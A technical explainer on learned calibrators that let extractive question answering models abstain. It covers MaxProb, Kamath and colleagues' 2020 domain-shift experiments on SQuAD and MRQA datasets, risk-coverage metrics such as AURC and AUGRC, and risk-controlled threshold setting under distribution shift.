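# Learned calibrators for deciding when question answering models should abstain

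## What is a learned calibrator, and why would a question answering model need one?

A question answering model, here called the base model, takes a question, often with an accompanying text, and by default always returns an answer, whether right or wrong. A learned calibrator is a second model, trained separately, that estimates how likely the base model's answer is to be correct. The system can then abstain by withholding any answer whose estimate falls below a threshold. Users get fewer answers, but if the calibrator works, a larger share of them are right. Recent papers often call the calibrator a "correctness model". Selective prediction is the general term for any setting in which a model may answer or abstain on each input.

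### Extractive question answering and MaxProb

Early research on these calibrators dealt mostly with extractive question answering, where the answer is a span, meaning consecutive words copied from a passage that comes with the question. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) give the example of a passage on meteorology in which precipitation "falls under gravity". For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the correct span is "gravity".

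The model has no list of options to choose from, so every span in the passage is a candidate. A passage of $n$ words has $n(n+1)/2$ spans, which for a typical SQuAD passage of 137 words comes to 9,453. Scoring each one separately would be slow, and models avoid it by scoring the two ends of the answer instead. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, the paper that introduced the language model behind much of the early work, describe a simple version. The network reads the question and passage together and computes a vector $T_i$ for each word $i$ of the passage. Training on question answering adds two further vectors, $S$ for starts and $E$ for ends. The dot product $S \cdot T_i$ is a raw score for word $i$ as the first word of the answer, and a function called the softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

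$$P_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

The same formula with $E$ gives the end probabilities. The model then picks the span with the highest $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, where the end $j$ does not come before the start $i$. Within one passage, this means picking the span with the largest product of start and end probabilities. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) writes the rule this way for its own BERT model. If "gravity" has a probability of 0.8 as the start and 0.9 as the end, the product for that span is 0.72. Some models make the end depend on the start. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (2017), for example, multiplies the start probability by the probability of the end given that start.

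MaxProb is the probability of the winning span, used directly as a confidence score. In the notation of Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, a base model $f$ assigns a probability $f(y \mid x)$ to each span $y$ for an input $x$, and

$$c_{\text{MaxProb}} = \max_{y} f(y \mid x).$$

The system answers if $c$ is at least a threshold $\gamma$ and abstains otherwise. Raising $\gamma$ lowers coverage (the share of questions answered) and usually also lowers risk (the share of those answers that are wrong).

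MaxProb requires no extra computation and often works well, but the softmax only compares spans within one passage. The probabilities must sum to one however strange the passage is, so a low-scoring span can get most of the probability if the other spans score even lower.

### Source and unseen domains

That weakness matters most when users ask questions unlike those in the training data. The source domain is the kind of data the developer used to train the base model. A known outside domain is a different kind for which the developer has some labelled examples, and an unseen domain appears only once the system is in use. Kamath and colleagues treated each dataset as a domain. They used SQuAD as the source and tested on an even mixture of SQuAD and one unseen dataset, reasoning that only some of the questions a real system receives will be unfamiliar.

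Their data came from the MRQA shared task, for which Fisch and colleagues had converted 18 datasets to one format. In this format, the passage always contains the answer and is cut off at 800 tokens (words or pieces of words). Six of the datasets recur throughout the literature on calibrators. The table gives their average lengths, as reported by Fisch and colleagues, and the exact-match accuracy that Kamath and colleagues measured for a BERT model trained only on SQuAD. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it equals a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles.

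| Dataset | Questions | Passages | Tokens per question / passage | Exact match, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers wrote them with the passage in view | Wikipedia paragraphs | 11 / 137 | 81 |
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers wrote them from a headline and summary only | CNN articles | 8 / 599 | 40 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia and quiz-league websites | Web text from Bing searches | 16 / 784 | 48 |
| SearchQA | Clues from the quiz show Jeopardy!, phrased as statements | Snippets from Google searches | 17 / 749 | 18 |
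| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers wrote them to require facts from two paragraphs | Pairs of linked Wikipedia paragraphs | 22 / 232 | 45 |
| Natural Questions | Real queries to Google | Wikipedia passages | 9 / 153 | 43 |

Accuracy falls by 30 points or more outside SQuAD, and MaxProb falls too little to match. Kamath and colleagues found that among answers with a MaxProb of 0.6, about 80% were right for SQuAD questions and about 45% for other questions. A single threshold therefore withholds too many correct answers to SQuAD questions and lets through too many wrong answers to the others.

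### How to build one

A calibrator is a binary classifier. Its training examples are questions that the base model has already answered, each with the label "base model right" or "base model wrong". It outputs the probability of "right", and that number replaces MaxProb as the confidence score. The steps run in this order, with details from the 2020 experiments:

1. Train the base model on the source domain. Kamath and colleagues used the smaller of the two BERT models and made two passes over SQuAD.
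2. Set aside questions that the base model did not train on. Models do better on their own training questions than on new ones, so labels from those would contain too few errors and the wrong sort. The 2020 set had 2,000 SQuAD questions and 2,000 from a known outside domain.
3. Run the base model on these questions and record some features of each case. There were seven: the five highest span probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the predicted answer.
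4. Compare each answer with the reference answers and label it right or wrong.
5. Train the classifier. This was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It learned from 80% of the examples, and the other 20% served to tune its settings.
6. Set the threshold. A developer who wants 80% accuracy can look for the lowest threshold at which the answered questions in a labelled sample reach it. The figure will only carry over if later questions resemble that sample.

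The outside examples in step 2 were the new ingredient, and they improved abstention on domains that neither model had seen.

The calibrator doesn't change the base model or its answers, so a base model that gets 60% of questions right still gets 60% right if the system answers everything. Computing these seven features requires only the base model's inputs and outputs, and a random forest is quick to retrain when new outside examples arrive.

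Step 4 labels some good answers as wrong in the calibrator's training data. Exact match would mark "under gravity" wrong if the only reference answer were "gravity". When Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues scored human answers against other people's answers to the same SQuAD questions, only 77.0% matched exactly, and most mismatches were due to inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

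### Calibration, outliers and unanswerable questions

The name is unfortunate, because calibration has an older meaning in statistics that asks for something else. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about three of every ten days to which the forecast gave a 30% chance. For a question answering model, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, write the condition as

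$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer and $Y$ the true one. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between the two sides.

Confidence scores used to decide when to abstain only have to rank right answers above wrong ones; they don't have to be calibrated. Kamath's master's thesis, *Selective Prediction under Domain Shift for Question Answering* (2020), gives an example in which confidences rise evenly from 0 to 1 across a test set, with all the wrong answers ranked below the right ones. These scores are badly calibrated, yet a single threshold separates all the right answers from the wrong ones. Conversely, a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help decide which answers to withhold.

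Rescaling MaxProb cannot help, because any correction that keeps higher values higher leaves the questions in the same order, and the system abstains on the same ones at a given coverage. Separate corrections for SQuAD and for everything else would change the order, but the system has no label for which domain a question came from. A calibrator can do better only because it has other inputs, such as the passage length and the probabilities of the runner-up spans.

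Outlier detection flags inputs that differ from the training data. As the table shows, the SQuAD model got between 40% and 48% of questions right on four of the five outside datasets, and abstaining on every outlier would discard all of those correct answers. It would also not catch the 19% of SQuAD questions that the model got wrong.

Recognizing unanswerable questions is a different task from predicting whether a particular model will fail on a question that others may find easy, which is what a calibrator does. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD to make SQuAD 2.0. One asks for the name of a 1937 treaty. Its passage mentions a treaty on whales from that year without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, so no reader could answer the question from the passage. When Kamath and colleagues treated every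 question below a calibrator threshold as unanswerable, they reached 54.0 exact match on SQuAD 2.0, against 48.9 for the majority baseline. They attributed the poor result to how closely the unanswerable questions resemble ordinary SQuAD questions. Training the base model on SQuAD 2.0 also barely changed the calibrator's performance under domain shift.

### Origins before 2020

Systems could reject inputs long before neural question answering. In 1957, C. K. Chow gave a character recognition system a "rejection channel" for ambiguous characters, although Kamath notes that the method assumed full knowledge of the underlying probabilities. John Platt's 1999 method was closer to a learned calibrator. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts the raw score of a support vector machine, a classifier that does not output probabilities, into a probability. Later calibrators also fit a second model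 to the output of the first, but gave the second model more information.

In question answering, judging a proposed answer was called answer validation. IBM's Watson is the best-known case. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, set out to match human champions on Jeopardy!, where contestants lose money for a wrong response but not for staying silent. Slides from IBM Research (2010) show more than 100 analytics scoring the evidence for candidate answers, and learned models weighing those scores to produce a final answer and a confidence. But Watson was a pipeline of many hand-built parts, and its evidence scores have no direct counterpart in a single network that predicts an answer span directly from a passage.

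Two later systems applied the idea to neural networks. In *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018) studied models that translate ordinary sentences into formal commands or code. Their features included how much the output probability varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network, how many input words were new to the parser, and how evenly matched the top candidates were. They trained boosted decision trees on held-out data as a regression model, not a yes-or-no classifier, to predict each output's F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers. On a dataset of "if this, then that" rules, the rank correlation between confidence and F1 was 0.625 with their method, compared with 0.477 with the parser's own probability.

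In *Quizbowl*, Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019) studied a trivia game in which players hear a question word by word and may interrupt to answer. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong interruption loses 5. Their base model, the "guesser", proposed answers as the clues came in, and a separate "buzzer" used the guesser's ten highest scores to predict whether its top guess was right. They trained the buzzer on questions that the guesser had not trained on. With a fixed threshold on the guesser's top score, the estimated chance of beating a human player was 0.013. The best learned buzzer raised it to 0.302, and a perfect one would have reached 0.502. Part of that gain probably came from tracking how the guesses changed from one word to the next, which ordinary question answering does not allow.

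Dong et al. and Rodriguez et al. each used the same kind of data for training and testing. Kamath et al. say they were the first in language processing to study abstention when some test questions come from a different source than the training data.

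## How is abstention scored when questions come from several domains?

Abstention trades the number of answers against their quality, so any single rate of right or wrong answers can mislead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare a hypothetical model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Across all questions, the first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) and the second gives more right ones (72% against 4.95%). Neither figure shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%. They therefore compare systems at the same coverage, where a system can only lower its risk by generating fewer wrong answers or choosing better which ones to withhold.

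### Coverage, risk and the area under the curve

Take a test set of $N$ questions. Let $c_i$ be the confidence score for question $i$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the base model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a threshold $\gamma$,

$$\text{coverage}(\gamma)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i\ge\gamma],\qquad \text{risk}(\gamma)=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[c_i\ge\gamma]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i\ge\gamma]},$$

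where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on the answered questions is one minus risk. As $\gamma$ falls, the system answers more questions, in order of confidence, and plotting risk against coverage at each step gives the risk-coverage curve. If $R_k$ is the risk on the $k$ most confident answers, the two usual summaries of the curve are

$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k,\qquad \text{coverage at 80\% accuracy}=\max\{k/N : R_k\le 0.2\}.$$

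The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over every possible coverage, and papers often multiply it by 100. Coverage at 80% accuracy is based on one point on that curve. Answers with equal scores have no natural order, so *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, uses the expected risk over random orderings of the tied answers.

Suppose a system ranks ten answers from most to least confident, and they turn out as follows.

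| Questions answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest answer | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Accuracy so far, % | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 83 | 86 | 75 | 78 | 70 |

Accuracy falls to 80% at the fifth answer, rises, then falls below 80% at the eighth and stays below it. Coverage at 80% accuracy is therefore 70%. The AURC, which is the average of the ten risks, is 0.128.

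A perfect ranking would put all seven right answers first. The system could then answer an eighth question wrongly and still have 87.5% accuracy, but a ninth would bring it down to 77.8%. So the best possible coverage is 80% and the best possible AURC is 0.065.

### The ceiling set by the base model

The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any base model. Let $a$ be its accuracy when it answers everything. A perfect ranking produces no errors until coverage reaches $a$, and after that every further answer is wrong. At a coverage $c$ above $a$, accuracy is $a/c$ and risk is $(c-a)/c$. Accuracy hits 80% when $c=a/0.8$ (a base model with $a$ above 0.8 can answer everything). The area under the curve is

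$$\int_a^1 \frac{c-a}{c}\,dc=(1-a)+a\ln a.$$

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) derives this expression and subtracts it from AURC to get "excess AURC", which is zero for a perfect ranking. The integral assumes a large test set. For $a=0.7$ it gives 0.050, while the exact value for ten questions is 0.065. On 10,000 images, however, the paper reports 0.04800 from the integral and 0.04802 from the exact sum.

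The formulas give the same "best possible" figures that Kamath and colleagues reported for their mixtures of SQuAD and one outside dataset. Each mixture is half SQuAD, so its base accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on SQuAD (80.95%) and on the other dataset.

| Other half of the mixture | Base accuracy, % | Best coverage at 80% accuracy, % | Best AURC (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.7 | 80.9 | 7.1 |
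| HotpotQA | 62.9 | 78.6 | 7.9 |
| Natural Questions | 61.9 | 77.3 | 8.4 |
| NewsQA | 60.7 | 75.9 | 9.0 |
| SearchQA | 49.5 | 61.8 | 15.7 |
| Mean | 59.9 | 74.9 | 9.64 |

The reported values are 74.92% and 9.64. The AURC formula must be applied to each mixture separately. Applying it to the mean accuracy of 59.9% gives 9.39, because the formula is not linear and SearchQA pulls the average up.

MaxProb averaged 48.2% coverage on these mixtures, almost two-thirds of the maximum that any confidence score could achieve with that base model. Its AURC was 20.54, and the best possible was 9.64. Kamath and colleagues therefore compared pairs of datasets by the share of the gap between MaxProb's AURC and the best possible AURC that a calibrator closed.

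### What the scores hide

A better base model improves AURC even if its confidence scores rank answers no better. When Kamath and colleagues trained base models on SQuAD plus 2,000 outside examples, MaxProb's AURC fell from 20.54 to 19.61, and the best possible AURC fell from 9.64 to 8.83. Excess AURC, the difference between the two, only fell from 10.90 to 10.78, so the drop in the best possible AURC accounts for most of the improvement. Excess AURC also varies with the error rate, so it is not a pure measure of ranking either.

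AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't reflect how often the base model is right. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the ten-question example, 17 of the $7\times3=21$ such pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.81. Perfect scores give an AUROC of 1 whether the base model is right 95% of the time or 5% of the time. But if accuracy must be at least 80%, the first system could answer every question and the second only 6% of them.

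The weighting inside AURC is less obvious. An error at rank $j$ raises the risk at every later step, so it adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{j}+\frac{1}{j+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

to the total, a weighting that *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) writes with harmonic numbers. With ten questions, an error in first place costs 0.29 and an error in last place 0.01. For large test sets, the weight in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) is $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of answers with lower confidence. This is 0.69 at the median and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and it grows without limit. In a test set of 8,000 questions, the size that Kamath and colleagues used, one error at the very top adds about as much as 14 errors in the middle.

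In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) reported a comparison on the image dataset CIFAR-10 in which the system with lower accuracy and lower AUROC got the better AURC. A few of the other system's 446 errors were made with very high confidence, which worsened its AURC, and the images involved were ambiguous or mislabelled. Valid answers that exact match marks as wrong could have the same effect in question answering.

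Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of wrong answers let through by all $N$ questions instead of by the number answered, and takes the area under that curve. It depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six image datasets. However, AURC penalizes confident errors heavily, which a developer may want. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) kept excess AURC as its main measure for that reason, and found that AUGRC ranked methods in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91).

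With a small change to the ten-question example, which ranking scores better depends on the measure. Ranking A is the original. In ranking B, the wrong answers come fourth, ninth and tenth.

| Measure | Better | Ranking A | Ranking B | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 80% accuracy | higher | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| AURC | lower | 0.128 | 0.141 | 0.065 |
| Excess AURC | lower | 0.063 | 0.076 | 0 |
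| AUROC | higher | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.045 |

B reaches the best possible coverage at 80% accuracy, but A has the better AURC, and the two tie on AUROC and AUGRC. A developer who knows the required accuracy should care most about the first row. AURC averages risk over all coverages, including ones so low that nobody would deploy the system there.

### The effect of the mixture

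When questions come from several domains, a system can score well under these formulas just by telling the domains apart. A system that answered every SQuAD question and no others would have 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. That beats MaxProb's 48.2% coverage, even though the system couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones within either domain. It would not meet a target of 90% accuracy. AUROC can also reward separating domains. At the average accuracies in the 2020 experiments, a score that only separated SQuAD from the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on the mixture and 0.5 within each half.

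The proportion of questions from each domain also affects the comparison. Kamath and colleagues varied the share of SQuAD questions in both the calibrator's training data and the test set. The calibrator's advantage over MaxProb in AURC was close to zero when all or none of the questions came from SQuAD, and much larger in between. A result on an even mixture is therefore weak evidence of how much a calibrator would help a system whose users ask almost entirely unfamiliar questions.

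Expected calibration error can hide the domains altogether. It sorts answers into $B$ bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{mean confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. If a bin at a MaxProb of 0.6 held equal numbers of SQuAD answers (about 80% right) and outside answers (about 45% right), 62.5% of them would be right overall, and ECE would register a gap of 2.5 points where the gaps by domain are 20 and 15.

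Papers also use "AUC" for different metrics. Kamath and colleagues use it for AURC, where lower is better, as do Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, use it for the area under a curve of F1 against coverage, where higher is better and the base model's own F1 keeps the score below 100.

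Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, describe AUROC as the area under a plot of risk against coverage. A smaller area under that curve would be better, but in one of their comparisons the reported value rises from 58.0 for MaxProb to 70.3 for their best calibrator, while coverage at 80% accuracy also improves. The numbers are therefore probably ordinary AUROCs with the wrong description.

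### Setting the threshold in advance

Published figures for coverage at 80% accuracy come from thresholds that researchers found with the test labels. Kamath and colleagues define the measure as the "maximum possible coverage" for a given risk, which is fair for comparing rankings. A developer has to set the threshold without labels for users' future questions, so the realised risk will be above or below the target. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures this gap with "target calibration error", the average of $|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)-\alpha|$ over a range of target risks $\alpha$, which also counts excessive caution as an error.

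Picking the lowest threshold that reaches 80% accuracy on a labelled sample is risky, because accuracy at that threshold may be high in that sample by chance. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, instead require an upper confidence bound on the risk to meet the target. They state the rule for uncertainty scores; the version for confidence scores is as follows.

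1. Choose a target risk $\alpha$, an acceptable probability of failure $\delta$ and a list of $K$ candidate thresholds, before seeing any labels.
2. Run the system on labelled calibration questions. At each threshold, count the answers $n$ that it lets through and the wrong answers $w$ among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true risk at each threshold, with confidence $1-\delta/K$.
4. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is no higher than $\alpha$. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

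Two bounds are available for step 3. The Hoeffding bound is simple:

$$\frac{w}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The Clopper-Pearson bound is exact for counts of independent errors and usually tighter than the Hoeffding bound. It is the error rate at which $w$ or fewer errors in $n$ answers would have a probability of $\delta/K$. For a single threshold and $\delta=0.05$, one error in seven answers gives an observed risk of 14% but a Clopper-Pearson bound of 52%. With 100 errors in 700 answers, the observed risk is the same, but the bound is about 17% (19% with Hoeffding). Even with no errors, certifying 20% risk takes at least 14 answers, and certifying 10% takes at least 29.

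Each bound fails with probability at most $\delta/K$, so the chance that any of the $K$ bounds fails is at most $\delta$. If none fails, every threshold that passes has a true risk of at most $\alpha$, so the developer can pick any of them. If the confidence scores rank answers badly, the guarantee still holds, but the rule answers fewer questions or returns nothing.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, got 27.1% of questions wrong on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. The confidence score was based on how much ten sampled answers disagreed in meaning. With a target error rate of 20% among answered questions and the Clopper-Pearson bound, the system answered 87.4% of test questions and got 19.0% of those wrong, on average over 100 random splits of the data. Caution reduced coverage only slightly, since the most questions the system could answer at a 20% error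 rate is $72.9/0.8$, or 91.1%, which would include every question the model got right.

A 5% target was much harder to meet with the older Vicuna-13B. The rule found no threshold in 86 of the 100 splits, and in the other 14 the mean risk was 5.5%. The theorem permits this because it limits only how often the procedure returns a threshold that misses the target, and finding no threshold counts as a success. When the procedure rarely returns a threshold, a large share of those it does return can miss the target.

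The theorem also doesn't quite cover these experiments. Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score as a threshold and used $\delta$ in place of $\delta/K$. They argued that risk changes almost steadily with the threshold and that testing thresholds in a fixed order makes the correction unnecessary. But fixed-order testing has to stop at the first failure, and their pseudocode continues to the end and keeps the last threshold that passes.

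Scanning thresholds without enough of a margin can break a guarantee even when nothing about the data changes. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an exact example with 25 calibration questions, where another published rule with a 20% risk target has a risk of 20.8%. The method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) limits the problem by trying only about $\log_2 m$ thresholds for $m$ labelled examples and accounting for each in the bound.

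### Why the guarantee lapses in a new domain

All of these guarantees assume that calibration questions and future questions come from the same distribution, with the same model and settings. The upper bound applies only to the risk on that distribution. If users start asking other kinds of questions, the true risk at the chosen threshold changes and the bound no longer applies. Collecting more calibration data from the old distribution doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the old risk more precise.

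A change in proportions is enough. Suppose a share $s$ of questions comes from the source domain, the system answers a fraction $q_S$ of them with risk $r_S$, and the corresponding figures for outside questions are $q_O$ and $r_O$. Overall risk is

$$\frac{s\,q_S r_S+(1-s)\,q_O r_O}{s\,q_S+(1-s)\,q_O}.$$

If a system answers 80% of source questions with 10% risk and 40% of outside questions with 40% risk, its overall risk on an even mixture is 20%. When source questions make up only a fifth of the total, the overall risk rises to 30%, even though coverage and risk within each domain are unchanged. An unseen domain adds a further problem because $q_O$ and $r_O$ also change, and the developer has no labels to estimate them.

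In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested how a change in the mix of question difficulty affects risk on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They set a threshold for 10% risk on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard questions to half. Risk exceeded 10% in 47% of trials with the model Qwen3-4B and in 32% with Llama-3.1-8B. The same rule missed the target in 11% and 9% of trials without the shift, so the shift did not cause all of these failures. They had defined difficulty by the same score they were thresholding. When they used another model's score to define difficulty, risk exceeded 10% in 31% and 36% of trials.

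Separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels reduced the failures to zero for both models in the original test. This works because overall risk is a weighted average of the risks in each group, so if every group's risk is below 10%, the risk for any mixture of them is too. But the system has to identify which group a question belongs to, and the developer needs labelled examples from each group, neither of which is possible for an unseen domain.

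A threshold can also miss its risk target when the prompt changes but the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the old threshold gave 20.3% risk against the 10% target. A new threshold, set with labelled examples under the new prompt, lowered risk to 6.7% but also reduced coverage from 67% to 36%.

A transferred threshold can also be too strict. With a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark, Qwen3-4B answered no ARC questions and Llama answered 29%, compared with about 70% for Llama when the threshold was set on 500 labelled ARC questions. Salem and colleagues also report zero coverage for transfer from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, and attribute this to incompatible score distributions. But coverage was zero even with thresholds set on TriviaQA itself, so the transfer can't be the whole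 explanation.

Risk can stay near the target even when the guarantee is lost. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on one benchmark of long factual texts kept risk broadly near the target on another. However, the two benchmarks test a similar task, and nobody could have known beforehand that the thresholds would work on the second benchmark.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, and instead count how often risk exceeds the target. They studied language models that choose among fixed options, and certified thresholds for 10% risk on familiar data plus two outside datasets that did not appear in the tests. With MaxProb, risk exceeded the target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests on shifted data, depending on the base model. With a learned score, from a small model trained to predict errors on the same kinds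 of data, it did so in 3 to 5. Both scores went through the same certification, so the difference came from how they ranked answers, not from a stricter rule for setting the threshold.

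## Does training on some unfamiliar examples help on domains never seen?

Training on some unfamiliar examples helps on unseen domains, but by less than the headline result suggests. In Kamath and colleagues' 2020 experiments, half of the test questions came from a domain that neither the question answering model nor the calibrator had seen. MaxProb could answer 48.2% of the questions at 80% accuracy, while a calibrator trained on SQuAD and one outside domain could answer 56.1%. A calibrator trained on SQuAD alone reached 53.7%, so the unfamiliar examples added only 2.4 points.

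### The experiment

SQuAD was always the source domain. Each of the other five datasets served as the known outside domain and was paired with each of the remaining four as the unseen domain, which makes 20 ordered pairs. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are averages over all 20.

| Use of the data | SQuAD | Known outside domain | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the base model (BERT-base) | full training set | none | none |
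| Training the calibrator (a random forest) | 1,600 | 1,600 | none |
| Tuning the calibrator's settings | 400 | 400 | none |
| Testing | 4,000 | none | 4,000 |

The experiment compares the mixed calibrator with two alternatives. The first is a calibrator trained on 3,200 SQuAD questions and tuned on 800 more. It has as much data as the mixed calibrator, so the two differ only in the kind of data. The second adds all 2,000 outside examples to the base model's training data and uses the new model's MaxProb to decide when to abstain.

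The known outside domain also has to be as hard in training as it will be in use. Kamath found that the SQuAD model got 60.0% of HotpotQA's training questions right but only 44.8% of its validation questions, because the validation set contains only questions the dataset's creators classed as hard. The researchers therefore kept only the hard training questions. Without that filter, the calibrator would have seen too few of the base model's errors.

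### Why a single MaxProb threshold fails

Suppose a model answers 100 SQuAD questions and 100 questions from outside SQuAD, all with a MaxProb close to 0.6, and gets about 80 of the SQuAD questions and 45 of the others right. A threshold just below 0.6 accepts all 200 answers, including 75 wrong ones, while a threshold just above 0.6 rejects all 200, including 125 right ones. No MaxProb threshold can accept only the SQuAD answers, which would give 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

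Some of the gap between 80% and 45% comes from grading. SQuAD has one reference answer per question in its training data but several in its test data, so the base model is marked right more often than its probabilities imply. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one reference answer, MaxProb was well calibrated on SQuAD, which would put accuracy near 60% at a score of 0.6. It was still overconfident on outside questions. If accuracy on those questions stayed near 45%, the domain itself would account for about 15 of the 35 points.

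### How much the outside examples add

| Method | AURC (×100) | Coverage at 80% accuracy, % | Coverage at 90% accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| MaxProb, base model retrained with outside examples | 19.61 | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 19.27 | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and known outside domain | 18.47 | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Perfect ranking, original base model | 9.64 | 74.9 | 66.6 |

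With the same 2,000 outside examples, the mixed calibrator had 4.3 points more coverage than the retrained model at 80% accuracy and 6.7 points more at 90%. Its AURC was 1.14 lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.69. The calibrator also had the better AURC at every other number of outside examples that Kamath and colleagues tried. Even a calibrator trained without outside examples beat the retrained model.

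That last result also shows that most of the gain came from having a calibrator at all. Mixing in outside examples accounts for 2.4 of the 7.8 points gained over MaxProb at 80% accuracy, 2.7 of the 8.4 points at 90%, and 0.80 of the 2.07 points of AURC, or between 30% and 40% of the improvement in each case. The confidence interval above is for the comparison with retraining. There is none for the comparison between the two calibrators, which isolates the effect of outside examples.

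A calibrator trained only on SQuAD can help elsewhere because some signs of a wrong answer, such as a close runner-up, probably mean much the same in any domain. Passage length transfers less well, because a random forest splits its training examples at cut-off values and so treats a passage longer than any it has seen like the longest ones it has. A forest trained only on SQuAD's short passages cannot learn how the base model does on a passage of 700 tokens. Including some of NewsQA's much longer articles in its training gives it some evidence.

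### Where the extra answers come from

Kamath and colleagues report what share of the answered questions came from each half of the mixture. Together with total coverage, this gives the approximate share of each half that each system answered.

| Overall accuracy | Kind of question | MaxProb: answered (right), % | Mixed calibrator: answered (right), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | SQuAD | 59 (92) | 76 (89) |
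| 80% | Unseen domain | 37 (58) | 36 (60) |
| 90% | SQuAD | 29 (97) | 46 (94) |
| 90% | Unseen domain | 14 (71) | 13 (72) |

Almost all of the additional answers were to SQuAD questions. The calibrator lowers its scores for unfamiliar questions, so the system can answer more of the familiar ones. It answers unfamiliar questions about as often as before, and at the setting labelled "80% accuracy", around 40% of those answers are still wrong.

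Some of those answers marked wrong were acceptable. The researchers read 100 errors drawn from the 1,000 most confident ones, with NewsQA as the known domain and TriviaQA as the unseen one. In 62, the base model gave a valid alternative answer or a slightly different span from the reference. With HotpotQA as the unseen domain, the figure was 34. These samples cover only the most confident errors, so the proportions may not hold for the rest.

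They also read 100 right answers that the system had withheld on each dataset. On TriviaQA, 45 required connecting distant parts of a passage, such as working out that "the tire company" was Michelin. In another 25, the passage lacked enough evidence for the answer. On HotpotQA, 65 of the right answers were the only plausible span in the passage, so the base model may have guessed. For example, the answer to one question was a length, and the passage contained only one length. Withholding a lucky guess lowers measured coverage, even though a low confidence score is reasonable in such cases.

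### A second experiment divides the credit differently

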